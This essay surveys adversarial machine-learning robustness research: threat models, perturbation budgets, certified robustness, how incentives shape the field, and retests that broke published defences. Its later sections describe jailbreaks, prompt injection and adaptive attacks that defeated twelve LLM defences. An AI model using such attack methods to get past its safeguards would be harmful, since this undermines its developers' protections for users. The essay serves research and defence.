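# Academic and Industrial Robustness Research: How Incentives Shape Which Reliability Problems Are Studied and Published

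## Robustness research and the people who do it

In machine learning, robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs differ from the data its developers trained and tested it on. The difference may be accidental, such as dirt on a camera lens, or deliberate. Researchers at universities and companies have studied the problem for more than twenty years, but unevenly. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a policy report, states that research on attacks against machine learning makes up less than 1 percent of academic AI research "by some counts". It adds that this research concentrates on a few attack types that may not resemble anything a real attacker would plausibly try.

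Incentives from universities, conferences and employers partly explain why some reliability problems attract papers and others don't. A problem may also attract few papers because it is technically harder, lacks public data, or involves a threat too rare to be worth studying.

### Ways a model can fail

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spammers who had worked out how filters classified email, and who then added harmless words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Each altered email is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong.

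The same filter also becomes outdated when nobody is trying to evade it. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) pointed out that the mix of spam changes as different products and scams come into fashion. A filter trained on last year's mail therefore meets messages unlike any it has seen. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Dalvi and colleagues warned against treating spammers' tricks as another case of it. Spammers change their messages in response to the filter, while methods for drifting data allow for change over time but not for change in response to the classifier.

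Other failures have little to do with the model itself. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The file listing the model's input features, which normally held about 60 entries, grew past the traffic software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. Visitors to customers' sites got error pages for about three hours. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack (Cloudflare, 2025), but there was none, and the model was not out of date.

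This last kind of failure may be the most common in practice, though the evidence is thin. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines and found that most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the difficulty of running any system across many computers. McGlohon (2021), in slides for engineers who keep large services running, listed similar common causes (badly checked rollouts, overload, and systems interacting in unexpected ways) but cited Papasian and Underwood for the list, so the slides aren't fully independent evidence. Findings from one pipeline at one company also can't establish how often models fail elsewhere.

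### Describing an attacker

Of these problems, deliberate attack has the most developed vocabulary. It starts with the threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, break each part down further. An attacker may want to get something past the system, make it useless for legitimate users, or extract private information from it. Some attackers can tamper with the training data (poisoning), while others can only alter what they send to the finished model (evasion). The application also limits what they can alter. Someone disguising malicious code to get it past a detector, for example, has to keep the code working.

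The attacker's knowledge gets the most attention. In a white-box attack the attacker can see the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli add that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, because someone attacking an image classifier knows that it takes in pixels and roughly what kind of pictures its makers trained it on.

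An attacker can do a lot with queries alone, at least against simple models. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that Dalvi and colleagues had assumed a spammer with perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers rarely have. Their attack starts with two messages, one that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. The attacker changes the blocked message one feature at a time to match the other until the verdict flips, which shows that the last feature changed affects the filter's decision. The attacker can then measure how heavily the filter weighs every other feature and choose the smallest change that gets the message through. For a linear filter (one that adds up a weighted score and compares it with a threshold) with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the number of queries stays manageable as the number of features grows.

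In experiments on images, what the attacker can do usually comes down to one number, the perturbation budget, written ε: the largest change to an input that the experiment allows. A typical budget is 8/255. Computers commonly store the brightness of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this attacker may touch every pixel in the picture but may not move any of them by more than 8 steps. (Whether real attackers respect such limits is a matter for the next section.)

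With a budget in hand, researchers can write down what they want from a robust model. The usual formula follows Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In the formula, x is an input and y is its correct label. The attacker considers every change δ whose size, written ‖δ‖, is no larger than ε, and picks the one that most increases the loss L, a number that gets bigger as the answer of a model with internal settings θ gets worse. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average of this worst-case loss over all the inputs the model might meet, drawn from the data distribution D. This average is the expected worst-case error. Attacking a model means solving the part inside the brackets, and training a robust one means looking for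 the θ that makes the whole expression small.

If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then R is the share of inputs on which an attacker with this budget can force a mistake. The robust accuracy is 1 − R, the share that the model still classifies correctly under any attack within the budget.

Nobody can try every change to a picture, so experiments can only estimate the maximum loss by searching for it, and this causes a good deal of later trouble. Mądry and colleagues searched with projected gradient descent, which works out which direction for each pixel would raise the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the picture back inside the budget if it has strayed outside, and repeats. Because a better attack might find a more damaging change, robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes any defence look good.

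Their networks' accuracy depended on the threat model. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, their best network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% under black-box attacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the figures were more than 89% and 95%. They concluded from these results that secure neural networks were "within reach".

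### Three workplaces and their rewards

University groups depend on papers, citations and degrees. A doctoral student has a few years to produce publishable results, so problems with a public dataset and an agreed score, such as robust accuracy on CIFAR10, probably look attractive. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* says that industry professionals and government researchers, as well as academics, face some pressure to treat small gains on summary metrics as the main sign of progress.

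Corporate research laboratories also reward papers and reputation, as well as usefulness to the firm, and these incentives can conflict. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning models, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In a public note, *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over that time, which he attributed to leaders who did not share his view that research on security flaws should be open by default. This is one man's account, and he deliberately left out the specifics. Yet he moved to another company, Anthropic, after considering a nonprofit and, briefly, a faculty job. His main reason was that people inside a firm that trains large models can influence their design before release, an opportunity a university can't offer.

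Product teams are responsible for keeping the service up, limiting financial losses from fraud and errors, and shipping new versions on time. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine learning engineers, found that they used on-call rotations and hand-written rules to keep downtime low. An earlier write-up of the interviews, *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), adds that they rolled back to previous models, and notes that the pressure to fix things quickly works against documenting what changed. Rolling back a bad model may be the most valuable thing anyone does for reliability that week, but it doesn't produce a publication, and people outside the company may never learn from it.

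None of these accounts tests the effect of incentives. A test would have to change only the reward and then see whether people picked different problems. The accounts are testimony about what each workplace values, and it is a fairly natural inference, but still an inference, that those values affect what people there study.

### The same people, from spam filters to language models

Academic and industrial robustness research overlap. The early work on evasion used spam, a commercial nuisance, as its test case, and Lowd was at the University of Washington while Meek was at Microsoft Research. Biggio and Roli list affiliations with both the University of Cagliari and a company, Pluribus One.

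The deep-learning strand began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), a paper led from Google. Three of its seven authors were at Google, and the others were at New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook. The team took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left a network 51% accurate, while much fainter changes, computed for that particular network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or training data.

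Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what networks learn, so their work was not obviously security research. Half of their paper concerns an unrelated puzzle about what individual units inside a network represent. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, had assigned a cost to each word their spammer altered, because an email disguised beyond recognition sells nothing. A cap on pixel changes has no such financial rationale, but it doesn't need one when the question is why a network's answer changes when the picture hardly does.

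The image work grew quickly anyway. By the end of 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in two years. They complained that newcomers who thought the field began in 2014 were rediscovering what spam researchers already knew. Researchers still study the small-change problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical treatment.

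Much of the attention has since moved to language models, where the concepts of perturbation budget and accuracy are hard to apply. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that an attacker may type anything, so there is no natural ε, and that a "harmful" answer is much harder to define than a misclassified image. They worry that another decade of work may yield little meaningful progress. They also record the opposing view, that the difficulty comes from finally tackling real security problems instead of toy ones. The four researchers come from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, and teams that retest other people's defences often combine university and company researchers in the same way, as one did in 2025. Carlini is one of the four, and within weeks of his move he had worked under the incentives of two different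 companies without changing his subject.

### Where a problem can drop out

Outsiders can't tell from the absence of a paper what prevented it. A reliability problem can disappear from view at any of six stages, and at each one, difficulty, missing data or the rarity of the threat may be a better explanation than anyone's incentives.

1. Choice. Somebody has to decide to work on the problem. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, say that researchers began with bare models and artificially limited attackers in the hope of working up to whole systems, and that after a decade the results on real systems remained limited.
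2. Funding and access. Somebody has to pay, and the researchers have to be able to get at the thing they want to study. Al-Maliki and colleagues put the early focus on bare models down partly to a shortage of publicly available complete systems, which is an obstacle and not a reward. Rando and colleagues describe a newer version of it, in which companies keep influential language models closed and update them without notice.
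3. Experiment. The work may fail, or give a result that nobody can score. Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's output is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that a defence with the same judge built in would look perfectly safe by construction.
4. Review. Referees may turn the paper down, or the authors may expect them to and never send it in.
5. Release. An employer may hold the paper back or wear its authors out with approvals, as Carlini says happened to him.
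6. Adoption. A published method may go unused. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that the amount of defence in place depended on whether an organisation had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. A firm that expects no attack has little reason to install a defence, however good the paper was.

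## Why research settled on small, bounded changes to the input

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow numerical search for every picture they altered, which made large experiments difficult. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

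Here η is the change to the picture and J is the loss that developers reduce when they train a model. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how the loss changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of that change. So every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. Anyone who can train a network already has the software to compute this.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that shifting every pixel by the same small amount can fool a network because the changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which gets large when a picture has thousands of pixels. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Mixing altered digits into its training reduced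 the figure to 17.9%. The paper thus gave other groups a fast attack, a defence and a before-and-after score that they could copy. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that the attack was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change that works.

Mądry and colleagues then formally defined the goal as a model with low worst-case loss inside the budget. On a handful of MNIST and CIFAR10 images, they started projected gradient descent, a standard attack, from 100,000 random points inside the budget, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. If so, a research group could closely estimate a model's true robust accuracy by running one off-the-shelf attack. They released their code and invited others to attack their networks in a public challenge.

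Limiting the size of the change also saves labour. An attacker's image is always new, so someone has to determine what it shows before a model can be scored on it. If the change is small, researchers can assume that an altered frog is still a frog and reuse the label from the public dataset without checking the image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this label propagation in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, and note that it is hard to evaluate a model automatically without it.

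Researchers can then sum up a paper's contribution in one number. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported 74% under AutoAttack, a widely used automated attack, and described this as a three-point gain over the previous best.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

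A CIFAR10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Each number may change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of its range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. That gives up to 17 settings per number and roughly 10^3780 possible pictures, far too many to try. But a person uploading an image to a website can send any picture that fits the format, and the allowed changes cover only about one in 10^3618 of those.

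The budget is also a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but wherever black meets white, the shift changes a pixel's value by 255, about 32 times the budget.

The assumption that a small change leaves a picture's label correct also fails for some images. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer showed what their labels said. Their projections for ever larger models also level off at about 90%, so a perfect score on this problem is probably neither attainable nor desirable.

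### The case against the standard rules

Gilmer and four colleagues wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game*. Four of the five worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's research laboratories, and the fifth was at Princeton. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset, may change it by no more than a set limit, ε, and succeeds if the model misclassifies it. Many of these papers justified their work as security research, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, but they couldn't find a compelling example.

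The attackers they could think of had other constraints. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match needs to get past a copyright detector, but viewers will put up with odd cropping or a thick border. A spammer who puts an ad into an image designs it from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of making small changes to its appearance.

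Gilmer and colleagues also described what they call the test set attack, in which the attacker alters nothing and submits ordinary pictures until the model makes a mistake. Against a model that is wrong 5% of the time this takes 20 tries on average. Many of the defences they reviewed lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, and so made this attack easier. (Goodfellow, one of the five, dissented in the paper itself. He thought that how easily an attacker can find and repeat an error matters more than how many errors there are.)

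Gilmer and colleagues' most telling evidence is an experiment on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained. At the time, nobody had broken the network within the limit on input changes it was trained to withstand. Gilmer and colleagues let the attacker change background pixels by any amount, but not the digit or a narrow margin around it. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six queries to find an error. The experiment tested only one network on one dataset, so it can't settle the matter for all defences, but this network's robustness within the limit clearly gave it very little protection against other changes.

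Gilmer and colleagues say that the number of papers written under these rules shows how "quantifiable" rules make follow-up research easier. Technical difficulty would explain that number about as well. As they admit, there is no obvious formula for determining whether an altered picture still has the same content, and some of the best available substitutes are themselves neural networks, which have the weakness under study. A problem that is easy to measure is easier both to solve and to publish, and the number of papers can't separate these two explanations. But difficulty can't fully explain the choice, because some researchers working on spam and malware managed to study more realistic attackers, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt their work from the criticism.

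### The case for a toy problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the bounded problem began as a deliberate simplification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wanted a problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Goodfellow added a footnote to their critique defending work on small changes as basic research that might later matter for security.

He also co-wrote the fullest reply, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), with Mądry and seven others. The paper concedes that the bounded threat model is "highly limited" and doesn't match real threats, but defends it on the grounds that a model which fails under small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. This follows almost by logic alone when the attacker can upload any image, since he can then upload the slightly changed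 ones too. It's less certain when he has to print a sticker and hope that a camera picks it up, because he can't set individual pixels.

They also argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible to refute or trivially false. A single image can be evidence against the claim that a model is "robust to changes of up to 8/255", so later researchers can correct earlier ones.

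Some reasons for the work have nothing to do with attackers. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but someone deliberately searching for the worst case might find one quickly. Carlini and colleagues say that if a determined search finds nothing, that is strong evidence against accidental failures too.

The reply makes a good case for using the bounded problem as a first screen, but a weaker one for spending years on improving the score. Moving from 46% to 74% would matter for security if the gains carried over to attackers with other constraints, but Gilmer and colleagues had already reported in 2018 that the best solutions mostly optimised the metric itself and did not seem to carry over. Carlini himself later argued for a change of direction. In his slides for a talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*,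 he gave his impression, without a count, that many researchers worked on known problems and far fewer identified new ones, and he urged his audience to study real systems.

### When the guarantee is the product

A robustness score measured against existing attacks may fall when somebody invents a better one, as has happened to many published defences. Certified robustness avoids this problem with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. It guarantees that, for a given input, no change smaller than some radius r will alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Researchers can then claim progress by increasing r.

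The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise of strength σ to each, has the model label them all and returns the most common label. A slight change to the original barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so a label that wins by a wide margin will also win for nearby pictures. The radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

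where p_A is a cautiously low estimate of the winning label's share, p_B is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, r comes to about 0.64.

This radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1). An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR10 picture by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.74, so this certificate does not protect against the full standard budget. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because the shares come from sampling. Interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each layer of a network could produce, gives exact guarantees but needs too much memory and time to be practical for large models.

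Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people misread such certificates. A certificate applies to the model's answer, whether right or wrong. If an attacker has already pushed a picture deep into the wrong class, the model can certify the wrong answer, and the radius may then be the distance back to the correct one. They call this "detection without distinction". In an extreme case, a useless classifier that gives every picture the same label, always with a 75% share, would certify every answer.

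Experimenters rarely run into this difficulty because their test pictures come with correct labels, which also make the bounded problem easy to score. A company that wants to rely on the guarantee for a picture from a stranger has no label to check against.

Cullen and colleagues concede that the point may look obvious, but its importance depends on how people read the word "guarantee". They worry that a firm with a certified model will see no need for other protections, even though an ordinary certificate is unlikely to cover a rotated image, and an attacker who can see the certificates can use them to help find inputs that fool the model. They say the result may be "security theater". They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think users are likely to be misled. That seems plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment showing that this happens. Their closest evidence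 is an analogy with differential privacy (a way of limiting what published data reveal about individuals), where a similar guarantee can be used as advertising.

Cullen and colleagues are more direct about incentives. They say that publishing conventions focused on state-of-the-art results make it challenging to do work comparing the memory use and running time of certification methods. Such comparisons are rare, though companies would need them to choose between methods. They also say that academics can't easily get access to the risk procedures of real organisations, and that findings from one organisation might not apply to another, which are problems unrelated to incentives.

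### Language models take the bound away

Rando and colleagues gave their 2025 workshop paper on language models a fairly mild title, about problems that were "getting harder". They called the 2026 version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the abstract's warning that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress, they changed "may fail" to "may be failing". The new title goes further than the argument supports, because if researchers can't evaluate defences reliably, they also can't be sure that there has been no progress.

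One argument is that robustness problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for chatbots than for image classifiers. Limiting the attacker to small changes made sense for images because the right answer depends on the picture. An attacker who swaps a photo of a cat for one of a dog has achieved nothing when the model answers "dog". But a chatbot should withhold bomb-making instructions whatever the user types, so the attacker has no original input to stay close to. Some researchers now even assume the attacker can retrain the model.

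Finding the worst case is also harder with text, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Researchers have tried automated searches for text that makes the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues describe these searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and say that people working by hand still find the strongest attacks. Defenders therefore have no equivalent of projected gradient descent to train or test against.

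Many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. A model that refuses every request would look perfectly safe, so evaluators must also measure usefulness, for which there is no agreed test. A proper experiment on poisoned training data needs a clean model for comparison, and a single training run can cost millions of dollars. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, is a partial exception to these difficulties because evaluators can check whether the model took a forbidden action, such as sending an email it shouldn't have sent.

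When researchers moved to language models, they could have defined a bounded problem for text, for example by limiting the attacker to a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues observe that the field has largely avoided such limits, which suggests that researchers do not choose problems only for easy scores. Perhaps they accepted the inconvenience because the new systems were important or because they had a chance to be early. But they can still optimise a formula, using the "Sure" target, and report a number from the automated judge, so the preference for easy scores may have survived in a rougher form. Nobody has tested either explanation.

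Besides the view that the field is finally tackling real problems, Rando and colleagues discuss three others:

- Stopping harmful answers might be easier than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs and needn't get everything else right. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.
- Companies may not need a robust model if layers of filters around it make failures rare enough. They accept that this protects users, but say that complicated and secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously.
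- Newer models are harder to attack than older ones, so progress is already happening. They allow that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that worst-case security has barely improved.

The last disagreement is partly about what to count. A company that wants fewer harmful answers this month can reasonably focus on the typical attack, but if the model can reveal sufficiently dangerous information, a single successful attack may be enough to do serious damage.

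Rando and colleagues propose that researchers state in every paper whether it serves real-world security or scientific understanding, and that readers judge it accordingly. A security paper could then report a clear and immediate danger without a precise measure of harm. Researchers who aim at understanding should pick a narrow, formal problem, much as image researchers did when they used ε to limit the size of changes to the input. Gilmer and colleagues asked for nearly the same declaration in 2018, and Carlini and colleagues wrote a year later that the motive for a study should determine how researchers evaluate it. Asking seems to have had little effect, since the request was still necessary in 2026, although none of the three papers includes a count of how many authors comply.

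## Why published defences fail when others retest them

A paper that proposes a defence usually reports how well the model holds up under attacks run by the paper's own authors. They choose the attack and decide when to stop looking for a stronger one, and a weaker attack gives their defence a better score. Since 2017, other researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences under the original authors' rules, and most of the scores have collapsed.

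### From idea to acceptance

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) considers someone who has spent six months building a defence. She can publish only if she doesn't find an attack that breaks it, because conferences don't accept negative results. Carlini doesn't believe that authors set out to do bad evaluations, but a good evaluation takes time, nobody insists on it, and any successful attack it finds can only prevent publication.

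The paper then goes to reviewers. Carlini estimated that authors had submitted 50 to 100 defences to each of the most recent rounds of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. There weren't enough qualified reviewers for them all, so a few were likely to be accepted only because nobody who knew how to test a defence had reviewed them.

Reviewers also often had no code to run. Carlini and Wagner (2017) studied ten defences in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and couldn't get the code for seven of them, even after contacting the authors. Access had improved by the time Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) wrote *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and they got the code for all thirteen defences they examined. But running the authors' code mostly reproduces the authors' attack. To find out whether that attack was too weak, a reviewer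 has to write a better one, which is far more work than a review normally involves.

Carlini adds that reviewers favour sweeping claims. In his experience, they reject good papers that claim to protect only against a limited attacker, yet any paper that claims strong results against every kind of attacker is basically wrong.

This sort of selection can fill a conference with overstated scores even if every author is honest. In an invented example, authors submit 100 defences, of which 5 work, and weak tests make 20 of the others look just as good. If the conference accepts the 25 papers with strong scores, the share with overstated scores rises from 20% of submissions to 80% of accepted papers.

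### Why the attacker has to know the defence

The easiest way to test a defence is with a static attack set, a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack takes more thought. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define it in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defence is then changed, it must be tested with a new attack.

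One of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner studied blurred each picture slightly before classifying it, in the hope of smoothing away any malicious changes. They first attacked the network as if they knew nothing about the blur, and 80% of their altered digits no longer fooled it once blurred. But blurring averages neighbouring pixels, a calculation like those the network already does, so they could treat it as part of the network and attack the whole thing. This second attack needed no larger changes than an attack on an undefended network, which showed that the 80% result had depended on the attacker not accounting for the blur.

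A success rate of 80% on a fixed test would be respectable in most of machine learning, where the inputs don't react to the system, but an attacker can look for the other 20% and send only those. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while the defender has to show that none does. No experiment can show that, so even if a defence survives a good adaptive test, another attack may still succeed.

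### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Carlini and Wagner retested ten defences from seven papers, all of which tried to detect altered pictures so that the system could reject them. Researchers had turned to detection because nobody had managed to classify such pictures correctly. Six defences did significantly worse than their authors believed, even against a strong attack by someone unaware of the detector. Against an attacker who knew about it, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

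Some of these defences relied on false assumptions about altered pictures. One detector measured how closely a picture resembled the training data, on the theory that altered pictures would look unusual to the network. On CIFAR10, however, 80% of the altered pictures scored as more typical than the originals.

Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Rounding the inputs, adding randomness or passing the image through a very long chain of calculations can make the gradient that standard attacks follow useless, so the attacks get stuck even though damaging changes to the image still exist. Using attacks that worked around this, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One team said it had never intended its method as a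 defence, though it had argued that the method was hard to evade. The two defences that held up were adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy, and a related method, which kept 15% when the changes allowed were about half as large.

The original papers sometimes contained warning signs. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros, had a reported accuracy of 80% under white-box attack but only 67% under black-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box figure should have been lower. In the retest, accuracy fell to 30%, worse than with adversarial training alone.

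Tramèr and colleagues say that the share of defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Their own attacks still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined. They(had) chosen these from the three big conferences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but they settled the list in advance and reported every result.

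*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* works through each case. One defence, k-Winners Take All, lets only the largest values in each layer of the network through. Its authors designed it this way to make gradients useless, but they tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps, too few for the attacks to converge. Adding the defence to adversarial training removed the protection that adversarial training gives on its own.

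The table gives five of the results from 2018 and 2020, all with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Retested by | Measure | Original paper | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 46% | 9% |
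| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | Robust accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Tramèr and colleagues | Share of altered pictures detected | 71.4% | 0% |

Tramèr and colleagues wrote to every team whose defence they had broken before submitting their paper, and offered to share code or altered inputs. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

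### A score that arithmetic rules out

Authors and retesters sometimes disagree. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre. Its authors claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.5. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) explains why no defence can do this.

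The brightness of each MNIST pixel, x, lies between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Whatever its value,

$$|x - 0.5| \le 0.5$$

so an attacker with this budget can turn every pixel to the same mid-grey. Every digit in the collection then becomes the same plain grey square. The model has to label identical squares without any clue to which digit each one used to be. There are ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so it will be right about 10% of the time. This holds for any model and any defence, and a figure of 60% can only mean that the attack in the experiment was not working properly.

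The paper also reported that its model scored 83% on ordinary pictures and 94% under attack. The authors replied that their defence removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answered that leaving the pictures unchanged would then be a better attack than the one they had used. An attacker can always do that, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy.

A bug in the evaluation code had made the defence look robust. When Carlini (2024) fixed one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%. The defence's developers added a new component, and Carlini changed one more line, which brought accuracy below that of an unprotected model. They changed the defence again, and he reduced accuracy to 0% by disabling one line of code during the attack.

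According to Carlini, the authors said they had left the extra component out of the paper because it wasn't fundamental to their method and space was short. He objected that if the defence fails without a component, the paper needs to describe it. Before publishing, he emailed them six times in six weeks about their next fix and approached the conference's chairs.

The same conference had accepted a similar paper a year earlier. That paper claimed that an attacker who could change every pixel by 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, would succeed only about 30% of the time. Changing each pixel by up to 1 is enough to turn any picture into any other, so such an attacker should always succeed.

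Building strong attacks takes expertise, but that can't explain why these papers passed review. Spotting their errors takes only the arithmetic above, which Carlini and his co-authors had already published twice. Carlini thinks the reviewers either couldn't do the job or were too overworked to do it, and he has some sympathy for them, since they are volunteers with their own deadlines.

### Twelve defences for language models

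Researchers who moved on to language models mostly stopped using adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers test new defences either with a fixed list of old malicious prompts or with a general-purpose automated attack that they don't adapt to the defence. They consider this worse than the testing done in image research a decade earlier.

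"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) retested twelve defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its maker's rules. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but in the retest most of the rates were above 90%.

- Two defences rely on careful wording of the prompt. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.
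- MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist injected instructions. Its authors had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same fixed attacks, and the retest reached 96%.
- PIGuard, a filter that screens incoming text, did better than the other filters, but the attacks still succeeded 71% of the time.
- MELON runs the model twice and compares what it does, using a prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.
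- Data Sentinel needed a different measure, because its authors had asked whether an attacker could also make the model do another job. The model did the attacker's job with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On selected tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

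Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test procedure, so the twelve results don't rank the defences. They also used plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much it would cost. A company may care a good deal about that cost, since most fraudsters will probably go elsewhere if breaking a filter takes a day on a cluster of expensive machines. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully stop unsophisticated attacks.

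Other researchers have reached similar results. *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 paper on a related defence, cites a separate team that got a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, one of the twelve. The team had made three changes to an attack that the defence's own authors had used. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a retest of eight defences against prompt injection in which attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one.

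### Retests in 2026

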